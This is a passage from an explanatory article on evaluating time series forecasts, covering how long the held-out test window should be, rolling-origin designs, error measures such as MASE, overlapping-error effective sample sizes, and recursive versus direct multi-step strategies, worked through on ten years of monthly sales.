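# Testing forecasts on held-out data: how long the test window should be, and how to compare recursive and direct multi-step methods

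## The parts of a holdout test

A time series is a run of measurements in date order, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity demand. A forecasting method uses the past of a series to estimate its future. Nobody can measure a forecast's error until the actual value is known, so evaluators usually run a holdout test, also called out-of-sample evaluation. They hide the last stretch of the data, forecast it from the earlier part, and compare the forecasts with the hidden values.

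The error measured in a holdout test depends on many decisions the evaluator makes. Suppose a company has 120 monthly sales figures, in thousands of units, covering ten full years from January (month 1) to December (month 120). It needs a forecast for each of the next 12 months.

### Why the fitted data cannot double as the test

If the company fitted a model to all 120 months and measured its error on those same months, the result would understate the model's forecast error. Fitting chooses the parameters that bring the model close to these particular values, including accidental ups and downs that will not recur.

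The size of the gap has a formula. Tibshirani and Wasserman (2015), in *Modeling Basics*, a set of lecture notes, take *n* observations, each equal to a true value plus independent noise of variance σ². On average, the squared error on fresh observations then exceeds the squared error on the fitted ones by

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{df}.$$

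The covariance measures how closely each fitted value follows its own observation. If a fitted value rises whenever its observation happens to be high, the model has fitted some of the noise. The degrees of freedom, df, measure this over the whole dataset, and in linear regression they equal the number of coefficients. A model that reproduces every observation exactly has *n* degrees of freedom. Its error on the fitted data is zero, but its expected squared error on new data is 2σ², twice the lowest that any model could achieve.

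In a slide for his machine-learning course at Caltech, Yaser Abu-Mostafa gives the expected errors of linear regression as σ²(1 − (d+1)/N) on the fitted data and σ²(1 + (d+1)/N) on new data, with N observations and d+1 coefficients. Suppose the company regresses each month's sales on the 12 months before it. The regression has 13 coefficients, and only 108 of the 120 months are usable as rows, because the first 12 don't have a full year of data before them. Since 13/108 is about 0.12, the expected errors are about 0.88σ² and 1.12σ², so the error on new data is about 27% higher. Both formulas assume independent rows, which past sales are not, so 27% is only a rough estimate.

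A model with very few parameters can forecast new data almost as accurately as it fits old data. In *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a chapter of Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, a one-parameter model of the Dow Jones index (the latest value plus the average daily change) has a root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, of 22.5 on the data used to fit it and 22.7 on one-day-ahead forecasts of new data. But errors on fitted data normally measure accuracy one step ahead, and the company needs forecasts up to twelve steps ahead. Forecasts usually get worse with distance, so even a one-step error measured on new data would usually be too low for next December's forecast.

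### Why the hidden part comes last

In many prediction problems, the evaluator can hold out a random fifth of the records and fit the model on the rest. This doesn't work for data in date order, because neighbouring records resemble each other. If March is in the test set and February and April are in the fitting data, the model only has to fill a gap between two known values, whereas a forecaster working in February would not have April's data.

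Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, measured how badly a random split can mislead. They took once-per-second records of fuel use from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker and split them 80:20, both at random and by date. Under the random split, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) had a root mean squared error of 17 litres per hour, against 77 for ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large coefficients. Under the split by date, the random forest's error rose to 188 and ridge's fell to 65. An evaluator who had split at random would have picked the wrong model and been confident in the choice, because ten different random splits gave nearly identical errors.

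One-second data is an extreme case because consecutive records are close to duplicates, and Chittamuru and colleagues expect little of this effect in daily logs. Their models also estimated fuel use from the ship's speed and surroundings rather than forecasting it from its own past. Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, found a smaller distortion in a forecasting problem. They trained a neural network on four years of daily temperatures, cut into short overlapping stretches that each held some inputs and the value to forecast. When they cut the stretches before dividing the data, some straddled the boundary and carried test values into the training data. This made the error look up to 20.5% lower than it was under ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data takes a turn as the test set, but usually less than 5% lower with a single split by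 date.

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) points to theory and experiments in which random splitting works for pure autoregressions, models whose only inputs are recent values of the series itself, provided the model captures the series well enough to leave its errors uncorrelated. This helps when data is short, because every month serves for both fitting and testing. But the evaluator has to check that the errors are uncorrelated, and the argument does not extend to methods such as exponential smoothing, which work through a series in order and cannot properly handle gaps. Splitting by date is the safer default for estimating the error of next year's forecasts.

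### Origins, horizons and windows

The *forecast origin* is the last date whose data a forecast may use. The *horizon*, written *h*, is the number of steps from the origin to the target. A forecast of month 111 from an origin at month 108 has horizon 3. The longest horizon, *H*, is 12 here.

The *estimation window*, of length *n*, is the data the evaluator fits a model to at a given origin. A *holdout* is any stretch of data kept out of the fitting. The evaluator uses one kind of holdout, the *validation window*, to choose among models or settings, and another, the *test window*, of length *P*, only to compute the reported error. In published work, "hold-out set", "test set" and "out-of-sample data" often mean the same thing.

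In a *fixed-origin* evaluation, the evaluator forecasts from a single origin. In a *rolling-origin* evaluation, also known as time series cross-validation, the evaluator moves the origin forward, forecasts again, and averages the errors over all the origins. The *stride* is the number of steps between one origin and the next. The estimation window can *expand*, always starting at month 1, or *slide*, dropping its oldest months to keep its length. In *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics* (2026), a window that covers [0, w] becomes [0, w+s] if it expands and [s, w+s] if it slides, where *s* is the stride.

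In the timeline below, each column is one year of the company's sales. E marks estimation data, V the validation window and T the test window. F marks the 12 months that the evaluator forecasts and scores from that row's origin, and a dot marks a year the row leaves out.

```
year of the series      1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9 10

one way to divide it    E  E  E  E  E  E  E  V  T  T

fixed origin
  month 108             E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  F

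rolling origin, expanding window, stride 12
  month 96              E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  F  .
  month 108             E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  F

rolling origin, sliding window, stride 12
  month 96              E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  F  .
  month 108             .  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  E  F
```

Year 8 changes from V to E in the lower rows because its data can rejoin the estimation window once the settings are final. The division is only an illustration. With a test window of months 97 to 120, a stride of 12 gives two origins, while a stride of 1 gives thirteen (months 96 to 108), each with all twelve of its targets inside the data.

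With a moving origin, the evaluator must also decide whether to re-estimate the coefficients at every origin, which forecasters call recalibrating, or to keep them and only feed in the new observations, which they call updating. The terms come from Tashman (2000), in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. He complained that researchers had paid attention to which series to forecast and which error measure to use, but had never formally analysed how to run a holdout test, so others had trouble replicating their studies. The design choices he examined were where to split the series, fixed or rolling origins, updating or recalibrating, fixed or rolling estimation windows, one test period or several, and how to spread a test over many series. For a single series he recommended rolling the origin, recalibrating, and using several test periods. By his account, few forecasting programs of the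 time did this adequately.

*Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) still describes a rolling-origin test by much the same list of settings: test set size, horizon, step size and type of window. Practice has changed more on recalibration, because large machine-learning models take a lot of computation to refit. Hewamalage and colleagues say the common practice is to update at each origin and retrain only occasionally.

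### Measuring the error

The error of one forecast is the actual value minus the forecast, $e = y - \hat y$. Over *N* scored forecasts, the mean squared error and the mean absolute error are

$$\text{MSE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum e^2,\qquad \text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum |e|.$$

MAE is in the units of the data and easy to explain. MSE penalises large misses much more heavily. Errors of 2, 2 and 2 have the same MAE as errors of 0, 0 and 6, but their MSE is 4 rather than 12. The choice also changes which forecast is best, because the median of the possible outcomes minimises MAE and their mean minimises MSE.

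Neither number means much without a benchmark. The standard one for seasonal data is the *seasonal naive forecast*, which repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, so the forecast for next January is last January's sales. The plain naive forecast repeats the latest value, so it always lags behind a seasonal pattern, as *Low-hanging fruit*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, points out. *Evaluating forecast accuracy* compares the two on quarterly Australian beer production for 2008 to 2010, where the plain naive forecast had an MAE of 57.4 megalitres and the seasonal naive forecast 13.4. A model could cut the plain naive error to a third and still be less accurate than the seasonal naive forecast. Hewamalage and colleagues complain that papers at leading AI conferences still test methods on seasonal series against non-seasonal benchmarks.

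The mean absolute scaled error, MASE, builds a benchmark into the measure. It divides the MAE of the forecasts by the MAE that a naive forecast has on the estimation window. In the seasonal version, with *m* months in a cycle,

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\text{MAE}}{\frac{1}{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

Hyndman and Koehler introduced the mean absolute scaled error in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (2006). One alternative was to divide each error by the benchmark's error on the same date, but that ratio becomes very large when the benchmark's error is close to zero, and its distribution has no defined mean.

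Suppose the company forecasts the first three months of year 10 from an origin at month 108:

| Month | Actual | Model's forecast | Error | Seasonal naive forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 109 | 50 | 52 | −2 | 46 | 4 |
| 110 | 50 | 47 | 3 | 49 | 1 |
| 111 | 61 | 60 | 1 | 58 | 3 |

The model's MAE is (2 + 3 + 1)/3 = 2 and its MSE is (4 + 9 + 1)/3 ≈ 4.7. The seasonal naive forecast has an MAE of about 2.7 and an MSE of about 8.7. If sales in the estimation window differed by 2.5 on average from sales in the same month a year earlier, the model's MASE is 2/2.5 = 0.8 and the benchmark's is 1.07.

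Over these three months, the model's MAE is 25% lower than the benchmark's. Its MASE is 0.8, which people often misread as "20% better than the benchmark". MASE divides the model's error in the test months by the naive method's error in the estimation window, which here covers earlier years, so the denominator changes when the evaluator moves the split.

### Two ways to reach month 12

To forecast a whole year with a model that only forecasts one month ahead, a forecaster can use the *recursive* strategy. The forecaster fits a single model and feeds each forecast back in as if it were data to forecast the next month. Twelve rounds cover the year.

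Under the *direct* strategy, the forecaster fits a separate model for each of the twelve horizons. Each model uses only data up to the origin, so no forecast depends on another.

Many economists call the recursive strategy "iterated". Marcellino, Stock and Watson, who use that term in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (2006), regard the choice between the recursive and direct strategies as an empirical matter. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) also lists a multi-output strategy, in which one model forecasts all the horizons at once.

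The word "recursive" has two meanings in forecasting. A recursive multi-step method feeds a model's forecasts back into it to forecast further ahead. In econometrics, the "recursive scheme" means re-estimating the parameters at each origin on all the data so far, that is, on an expanding window. Clark and McCracken (2011) use the term this way in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*. The alternatives are a "rolling" scheme, which uses a sliding window, and a "fixed" scheme, which estimates the parameters once, at the first origin. The models in Clark and McCracken's framework relate the value several steps ahead to what the forecaster knows today, so they produce direct forecasts even when the estimation scheme is "recursive".

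The company therefore has to decide how many of its 120 months to hold out, since each month held out can't be used for fitting. It also has to decide how to compare recursive and direct forecasts so that a lower error for one comes from the strategy and not from an accident of the test.

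## How long the test window should be

A longer test window gives a more precise estimate of a model's error because it averages over more forecasts. It also leaves fewer months for fitting, so the company tests a weaker model than the one it will use. Before forecasting next year, the company will refit on all 120 months, and nobody can test that model until next year's sales come in.

Brooks, Burke and Stanescu (2016), in *Finite Sample Weighting of Recursive Forecast Errors*, describe the same trade-off in economic forecasting. A short estimation window makes the parameters unreliable, and a short test window leaves so few forecasts that the measured error is noisy. They say most studies give no clear reason for their split, and they call the choice "subjective, capricious and tilted towards a long estimation period".

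The formula for the error of linear regression on new data gives a rough estimate of how much the lost months raise the error. With all 120 months, which give 108 usable rows, the company's 13-coefficient regression has an expected squared error of about 1.12σ². Hiding 60 months leaves only 48 rows at the first origin and raises the expected squared error by about 13%, to 1.27σ².

A long test window leaves fewer rows for training, which raises error most for models with many coefficients, so it can reverse a comparison. Suppose a rival model with two coefficients misses part of the pattern in sales, and its error would be 1.15σ² even with unlimited data. The larger regression has the lower error with 108 training rows (1.12σ² against 1.17σ²), but the rival has the lower error with 48 (1.20σ² against 1.27σ²). A company that held out half of its 120 months of data could therefore choose the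 rival, even though the larger regression would forecast better when both were trained on all 120 months.

### Counting the forecasts

If the evaluator holds out the last *P* months and forecasts from a new origin every month, the test yields *P* − *h* + 1 forecasts at horizon *h*. The first origin is the month just before the test window, and the last is *h* months before the end of the data, because a later origin would have a target beyond the data.

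| Test window *P* | Months left for fitting at the first origin | One-step forecasts | Six-step forecasts | Twelve-step forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| 24 | 96 | 24 | 19 | 13 |
| 36 | 84 | 36 | 31 | 25 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 49 |

If the company holds out 12 months, it gets only one error for forecasts made a year ahead, from a single December. Holding out a second year raises the count to 13, but those 13 forecasts provide much less information than 13 independent trials would.

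### Why overlapping forecasts count for less

Forecasts from neighbouring origins go wrong for mostly the same reasons. In a random walk, for example, each month's value is the previous month's plus an unpredictable shock. The best forecast of any later month is the latest value, so the twelve-step error is the sum of the next twelve shocks. A forecast of month 108 made at month 96 misses by the shocks of months 97 to 108, and a forecast of month 109 made at month 97 misses by those of months 98 to 109. The two errors share eleven shocks, so their correlation is 11/12.

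Ashley (2003) points out in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements* that even optimal *h*-step forecasts have errors that follow a moving average of order *h* − 1, so errors from origins up to *h* − 1 steps apart can be correlated.

For the random walk, errors from origins *j* months apart have correlation 1 − *j*/*h*. If the shocks follow a normal distribution, the squared errors have that correlation squared. Over a long run of origins, the variance of the average squared error is therefore larger than it would be for independent errors by a factor of

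$$1+2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{h}\right)^2=\frac{2h^2+1}{3h}.$$

At *h* = 12 the factor is 289/36, or about 8, so 24 overlapping twelve-step forecasts measure the average squared error about as well as three independent ones would. This equivalent number of independent forecasts is the *effective sample size*. (With only 24 origins the exact factor is nearer 7, which gives an effective sample size of 3.4.) The variance that accounts for the correlations is the *long-run variance*.

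The same thing happens with forecasts of a yearly figure. Krüger and Plett (2024), in *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts*, use 1,307 past forecasts of Germany's annual economic growth, made at varying distances from the end of the target year. In their model, two errors are certain to be independent only if the periods from forecast to target do not overlap. Forecasts made during one year for that same year therefore form a cluster of related errors. The 1,307 forecasts cover about 32 years, and Krüger and Plett doubt that statistical results for large numbers of clusters apply to so few.

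The next table shows both sides of the company's trade-off. The penalty is the extra one-step squared error of the 13-coefficient regression at the first origin, compared with fitting it on all 120 months. The noise is the standard error of the measured MSE divided by the true MSE, which equals √(2/*m*) for *m* independent, normally distributed errors. The twelve-step columns use the random-walk correlations.

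| *P* | Penalty from fitting on less data | Noise in the one-step MSE | Effective number of twelve-step errors | Noise in the twelve-step MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 41% | 1.0 | 141% |
| 24 | 3% | 29% | 2.1 | 98% |
| 36 | 5% | 24% | 3.5 | 75% |
| 60 | 13% | 18% | 6.5 | 55% |

The noise is larger than the penalty in every row, so a company that worried only about the penalty would choose too short a window. But between 36 and 60 months, the one-step noise falls by 6 points while the penalty rises by 8. For forecasts a year ahead, none of these windows is long enough to estimate the error well. Even a five-year window leaves a standard error more than half as large as the error being estimated.

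### How much data separates two methods

Choosing between two methods is often easier than measuring either one's error, because the same unexpected events affect both. The evaluator computes the *loss difference*, the error of one method minus the error of the other on the same target, and tests whether its true average differs from zero. The Diebold–Mariano test is a standard way to do this.

The average of *P* loss differences has a standard error of σ/√*P*, where σ is their long-run standard deviation. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects equal accuracy when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, 2.8 in all. Solving for *P* gives

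$$P=\left(\frac{2.8\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2 .$$

Suppose the gap between two methods' absolute errors varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 1.5 thousand units, and one method is truly better by 0.3 thousand on average. That would be a useful improvement on a mean absolute error of about 2 thousand. The difference is 0.2 standard deviations, so detecting it reliably takes (2.8/0.2)² = 196 independent points. For forecasts one month ahead, that means more than 16 years of hidden months, and the company has 10 years of data in total. If the twelve-step loss differences were as persistent as the squared errors of a random walk, the same comparison a year ahead would take about 1,570 monthly origins, or 130 years.

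With 24 independent points, the smallest difference the company can reliably detect is 2.8/√24, or 0.57 standard deviations. With 60 it is 0.36.

Forecasters usually ask how large a measured improvement must be to count as statistically significant. To answer this, Ashley simulated up to a million pairs of error series in which neither model was better, and recorded the ratio of error variances that 5% of the pairs reached or exceeded by chance. The table below restates his ratios as percentage reductions from the larger variance, which equals the MSE for unbiased forecasts.

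| Errors of the two models | 10 points | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 69% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| Correlation 0.5 with each other | 64% | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| Correlation 0.9 with each other | 41% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |
| Correlation 0.9 with each other, and 0.9 from one period to the next | 57% | 51% | 45% | 37% | 29% |

Ashley concludes that windows much shorter than 40 points are probably too short, and that detecting a 20% reduction in MSE (a ratio of 1.20, or 17% in the table's terms) typically takes more than 100. Windows of 40 to 80 points can work if the two models' errors are strongly correlated with each other, which he says is common. But the last row shows how much of that advantage disappears when each model's errors also persist over time, as multi-step errors do.

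In one of his examples, a time-series model of quarterly growth in the Dow Jones index had a 16% lower MSE than a no-change forecast over 96 quarters, from 1975 to 1998. The Diebold–Mariano test gave a significance level of 6%. Against a forecast of constant growth, the reduction was 8% and the significance level was 22%. So neither reduction was significant at the usual 5% level, despite 24 years of held-out data.

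Ashley's thresholds are also more lenient than the 2.8 formula. They are the smallest measured improvements that pass a one-sided test, so a model whose true improvement equals the threshold will pass only about half the time. For two models whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 and no persistence, a 20% reduction in MSE reaches his threshold at around 50 points, while the formula gives about 150.

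### Rules of thumb

Few forecasters calculate a window length this way. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, found no broadly accepted guideline in economics. Some researchers fix a minimum estimation window, such as the first 20 years, and test on the rest. Others reserve the last 10 or 20 years for testing. Machine learning has no convention either. *Hopformer* (2026), a paper on a neural forecasting model, sets split dates separately for each dataset to suit its frequency, horizon and history, and describes these splits as its own design rather than a benchmark convention.

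The best-known rule, as SAS's *Rob Hyndman on measuring forecast accuracy* (2016) reports it, is to hold out the most recent 20% or so of the data when there is enough history, and at least as many points as the longest forecast horizon. The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* adds that the share depends on the length of the series and how far ahead the forecast goes. Brooks and colleagues find that researchers often use about two thirds or more of the sample for the first fit.

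A fixed percentage of the series is hard to justify as a test window, because the number of points needed to separate two methods depends on how noisy the errors are, not on the length of the series. Twenty per cent of 50 months is 10, too few for even one forecast a year ahead. Twenty per cent of 1,000 months is 200, enough to detect a 0.2-standard-deviation difference between two methods one step ahead.

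The rule that the test window should cover the full forecast horizon has a better basis, since a shorter window contains no forecast at the longest horizon. *Greykite* (2022), the paper on LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends that each test period match the horizon the business needs, but it assumes several test periods with different start dates. If the company held out only 12 months, it would satisfy the rule but have only one twelve-step error.

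For seasonal data, the window should also cover whole cycles. If the company held out only 18 months, from July to December of the following year, the second half of the year would count twice, which could mask a model's failures every spring. *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025) uses test windows of 364 days for daily retail sales and 52 weeks for weekly sales, with horizons of 28 days and 13 weeks, so that no single season drives the result. Even when the window covers whole cycles, the targets at a given horizon may not. The company's 24 months give 13 twelve-step targets, two of them Decembers.

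The model sets a lower limit on the estimation window. A regression on the previous 12 months needs 25 months of data before it has as many rows as coefficients, and many more to forecast well. If the series is too short for both a decent fit and a decent test, Brooks and colleagues propose starting to forecast as early as possible and giving the early errors less weight. In the simplest version the weight is inversely proportional to the forecast's expected error variance, which for a linear regression is proportional to

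$$f=1+x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x .$$

Here *X* holds the inputs used to fit the model, and *x* holds the inputs for the new forecast. The second term is the uncertainty from estimating the coefficients, which is large when the model was fitted to little data or when the new inputs are unlike those in *X*. In simulations with small samples, this weighting picked the correct model considerably more often than the usual method. Brooks and colleagues tested it only on one-step forecasts, and they call it somewhat ad hoc because they have no proof that the weights are optimal.

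Calendar length is a poor guide to how long the test window should be when the important events are rare. *SeFEF* (2025), a framework for evaluating forecasts of epileptic seizures, sets the first training stretch at a third of the recording and each test stretch at half of that. It then moves the boundaries if either stretch has fewer than three lead seizures, roughly those that begin a new cluster. A sales forecaster could do the same with promotions or stock shortages, since a test window without promotions gives no information about errors during promotions.

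A single rare event can also decide the result. Ashley describes two models of American wheat consumption that other researchers tested on 16 quarters, from 1996 to 1999. One model's MSE was 19% lower than the other's, and the difference appeared significant at between 0.3% and 3%. But both models had forecast the third quarter of 1996 badly. Without that quarter, the reduction was 15% and the median significance level rose to 8%. A recession or a strike belongs in the test window if the company expects to forecast through another one. If the window is short, though, the evaluator should check how much of the result depends on that event.

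For the company, most of these rules lead to a test window of 24 months. That is 20% of the data, two full horizons and two whole years, and it leaves 96 months for the first fit. A window of this length can show that a model does much worse than the seasonal naive forecast, but neither it nor any other split of 120 months can reliably rank two competent methods that differ by 10%. Hansen and Timmermann found that tests have the most power when the split comes early, which supports using 36 months if the main purpose is comparison and the models have few coefficients.

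### Many series in place of a long window

Forecasting competitions have often used much shorter windows. The first M-Competition, which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, compared methods on 1,001 series. According to Forecast Pro, a forecasting-software company, the organisers held out the last 6 points of each yearly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 18 of each monthly series, and forecast them all from a single origin.

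By the counting rule, that is one forecast per horizon per series. One was enough because the organisers wanted to know which methods do well across many series, and averaging over 1,001 series smooths out chance results in individual series. A short holdout also left more of each short series for fitting. *Forecast Pro* objects that a single origin gives only a "snapshot", since placing it just before or just after a dramatic event can change the results completely.

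Many series make up for a short window only as far as their errors are unrelated. If the loss differences of *N* series have an average correlation of *r*, their average is as precise as that of

$$\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

independent series. With no correlation, 1,001 series count as 1,001. With a correlation of 0.01 they count as 91, and with 0.1 as about 10. Adding more series at 0.1 never gets past 10. A small correlation is easy to overlook and expensive, especially when all the series end on the same date and the same recession or holiday season affects them together.

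Zanotti's daily data, with 28,298 series of Walmart sales on the same dates, shows how large the apparent sample can become. A 364-day test window has room for 337 origins with a full 28-day horizon, which makes about 9.5 million forecasts at the longest horizon, all from a single year. The test can compare the models very precisely for that year, but it gives no evidence about how much the result changes from one year to the next.

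The company has one series, so it can't average across others. If it had figures for each of 200 products, those could help it choose a method for product-level forecasts, but a bad year for the whole business would still appear in all 200.

### When the series changes

All these calculations assume that an error from five years ago is as informative as one from last year. If the company moved half its sales online two years ago, errors from before the move are less informative about forecasts made now. Since the test window ends at the latest data, a longer window includes more of these older errors.

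Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, work out this second trade-off. They estimate a model's current error by averaging its errors over the last *k* periods. The estimate can go wrong by at most the largest change in expected error over those periods, plus a noise term that shrinks as *k* grows. If the expected error drifts by at most Δ per period and there is one observation in each, the bound behaves like

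$$(k-1)\Delta+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} ,$$

and the best *k* is proportional to Δ^(−2/3). A series that drifts eight times as fast calls for a window a quarter as long.

They then compared window lengths on two real datasets. The first covered 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, with abrupt changes in price. Each month, they chose among ten price models by each model's error over the last *k* months, then measured the chosen model's error. The second was the share of deep-learning papers among new machine-learning preprints over 200 weeks, which drifted slowly. For this dataset, they chose among five running averages.

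| Periods used to choose the model | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 (all history) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai apartments, MSE | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Deep-learning papers, excess squared error (× 1,000) | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

For apartment prices, looking back over the entire history gave an error more than a third higher than looking back four months. For the slowly drifting share, choosing on one week of data gave about four times the excess error of choosing on 64 weeks.

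Nobody knows the rate of drift in advance, so Han and colleagues also give a method that chooses the window from the data. It compares the average error over each window with the average over every shorter one. If a gap is too large for noise to explain, the method treats it as a sign of change and penalises the longer window. It scored 0.071 on the apartments, close to the best fixed window, and 2.4 on the papers, somewhat worse than the best fixed window.

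These results apply only partly to monthly sales. Han and colleagues assume independent observations, with a fresh batch each period, and leave seasonal patterns to future work. A four-month window on seasonal sales would test a model on only part of the year. If the business has changed, the company could shorten its test window to the last 12 months, but a window shorter than a full year would replace the bias from outdated data with a bias from missing seasons.

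### Setting the validation window

The apartment experiment was about choosing a model, which is done on a validation window. The evaluator can often make that window shorter than the test window, because a mistake in choosing a model does less harm than a mistake in the reported error. Han and colleagues prove that picking the wrong one of two models increases the forecast error by no more than the error in the estimated gap between them. If two settings are nearly equal, the evaluator may well pick the wrong one, but the company loses almost nothing. Someone will use the test error to set stock levels, however, so if it is 30% too low, the full 30% error carries into that decision.

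Comparing more candidates also calls for a longer test window, because it is more likely that one of them will score well by luck. Han and colleagues' guarantee for a whole list of models depends on the number of candidates only through logarithms, so ten times as many candidates call for a somewhat longer window, not one ten times as long.

The validation window still has to contain forecasts at the horizon the company cares about, because the settings that work best one month ahead may not be the best a year ahead. It should also be close to the test window, so that the choice reflects recent conditions. Zanotti uses a validation set of 112 days (four horizons) for the daily data and 26 weeks (two horizons) for the weekly data, with test windows of a full year. He uses it to calibrate prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the actual value, not to choose a model. The requirement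 still excluded 2,192 of the 30,490 daily series because they were too short.

*Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) selects models using only the first 70% of each series and uses the last 30% to evaluate the choice. With this split, an evaluator can refit the chosen model on the full 70% before testing it. *Hopformer* does not refit on the validation data, which saves compute for a neural network but means that the tested model was not trained on the most recent data before the test period.

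The company's smallest sensible validation window is year 8, which holds only one twelve-step forecast. If the company wants to tune settings specifically for forecasts a year ahead, it should validate on years 7 and 8 together. That leaves 72 months for fitting the candidates, and all 24 validation months can go back into the training data before the test.

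## One forecast origin or many

The company has set aside months 97 to 120 as its test window. The simplest test is to forecast the last 12 of those months once, from an origin at month 108. That year may have been unusual, and with only one origin the company also can't separate the effect of the horizon from the effect of the calendar. Month 108 is a December, so the one-month-ahead forecast is for January and the twelve-month-ahead forecast is for the next December. If the largest error comes twelve months ahead, the cause could be the long horizon or the Christmas season.

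A ranking from a single date can also become outdated quickly. In *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark that scores forecasting models on newly arriving data, the order of twelve models kept changing over four consecutive weeks.

### The procedure

Rolling-origin evaluation repeats the forecast from many dates. With a stride of one month, the company would proceed as follows:

1. Put the first origin at month 96, the last month before the test window.
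2. Fit the model on months 1 to 96.
3. Forecast months 97 to 108, using nothing dated after month 96.
4. Subtract the forecasts from the actual sales, and store each error with its origin and horizon.
5. Move the origin to month 97 and repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new month's sales included. Stop after the origin at month 108, the last one with twelve months of data ahead of it.
6. Average the errors at each horizon separately, and then over all horizons if a single number is necessary.

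This gives 13 origins and 156 forecasts. The company could continue to month 119, which would add 66 forecasts at the shorter horizons but none at twelve months. The overall average would then give more weight to the short horizons, where forecasting is usually easier.

When the error measure is a ratio to a benchmark, averaging it across origins can mislead. Suppose the benchmark misses by 1 and the model by 2 from one origin, and the benchmark misses by 9 and the model by 6 from another. The ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the model looks a third worse than the benchmark. But the model's errors total 8 and the benchmark's total 10, so the model's total error is 20% lower. Adding up the errors before dividing avoids this distortion.

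The first origin could also come earlier than month 96. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, requires at least 2*H* + 1 past observations before the first origin. That would be 25 months here, just enough to give the company's regression as many rows as coefficients.

### An expanding or a sliding window

*The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners favour an expanding window, especially when the series is short. The difference is small for the company. At month 108, an expanding window holds 108 months and a sliding window of the original length holds 96. By the formula for the error of linear regression on new data, losing that year raises the expected squared error by just under 2%. If sales behaved differently in the first year than they do now, dropping that year could easily reduce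 the error by more than 2%.

The test should use the same kind of training window the company will use in practice. If the company plans to refit on its whole history every month, a test with a sliding window would evaluate a slightly different method.

### The stride

A shorter stride gives more forecasts, but the extra forecasts overlap. The random-walk calculation used for the length of the test window also shows how much a shorter stride helps. For a long test, the table gives the number of independent errors equivalent to one year of origins.

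| Stride | Origins per year | One-step errors | Twelve-step errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 3 months | 4 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 1 month | 12 | 12 | 1.49 |

For forecasts one month ahead, each new origin adds as much information as the one before. For forecasts a year ahead, quarterly origins give 45% more information than yearly ones, and monthly origins add only another 3%. An evaluator who cares only about year-ahead forecasts can therefore use quarterly origins instead of monthly ones and lose very little information.

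The stride also decides which dates the test covers. With origins every December, March, June and September, all the one-step forecasts are for January, April, July or October. The same thing can happen with days of the week. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the 359-day test has 48 origins seven days apart, each with forecasts of the next 30 days for 38 houses. All 48 origins fall on a Sunday, so the score for next-day forecasts covers only Mondays. A stride of eight days would have covered every day of the week, with six fewer origins.

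Overlap also gives the months unequal weight. In the company's monthly design, months 108 and 109 are each the target of twelve forecasts, while months 97 and 120 are each the target of one. A strike in month 109 would affect the error at every horizon, while one in month 120 would affect only one forecast.

### Refitting, and what it costs

The number of model fits equals the number of origins at which the evaluator refits, times the number of candidate methods, times the number of models each method needs. Refitting at 13 origins takes 13 fits for a recursive forecast and 156 for a direct forecast, which needs a separate model for each of the twelve horizons. Linear regressions take seconds in either case. With a neural network that takes an hour to train, the recursive test takes 13 hours and the direct test takes six and a half days. Retuning over ten settings at every origin multiplies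 both times by at least ten.

An evaluator can avoid most of this computation by refitting rarely and only feeding in the new observations at each origin. That is a fair test if the company will also refit rarely. If the company plans to refit every month, a model fitted once at month 96 will be up to a year out of date by the last origin, and its error will partly reflect that.

### A gap between training and test data

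Some evaluators leave a gap between the end of the training data and the first period they forecast. This makes sense if the same delay exists in practice. If December's sales figures arrive only at the end of January, a forecaster working on 1 January has data up to November, so the test should withhold December too. If figures arrive promptly, a gap makes the test harder than the real task.

Direct models need a related precaution. If the forecast origin is month 96, the last usable training row for a twelve-step model pairs inputs up to month 84 with sales in month 96. A row with inputs up to month 90 has sales in month 102 as its target, which the forecaster could not have known at the origin. Evaluators who split rows by input date must therefore drop the last eleven rows before the origin.

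### When ordinary cross-validation works

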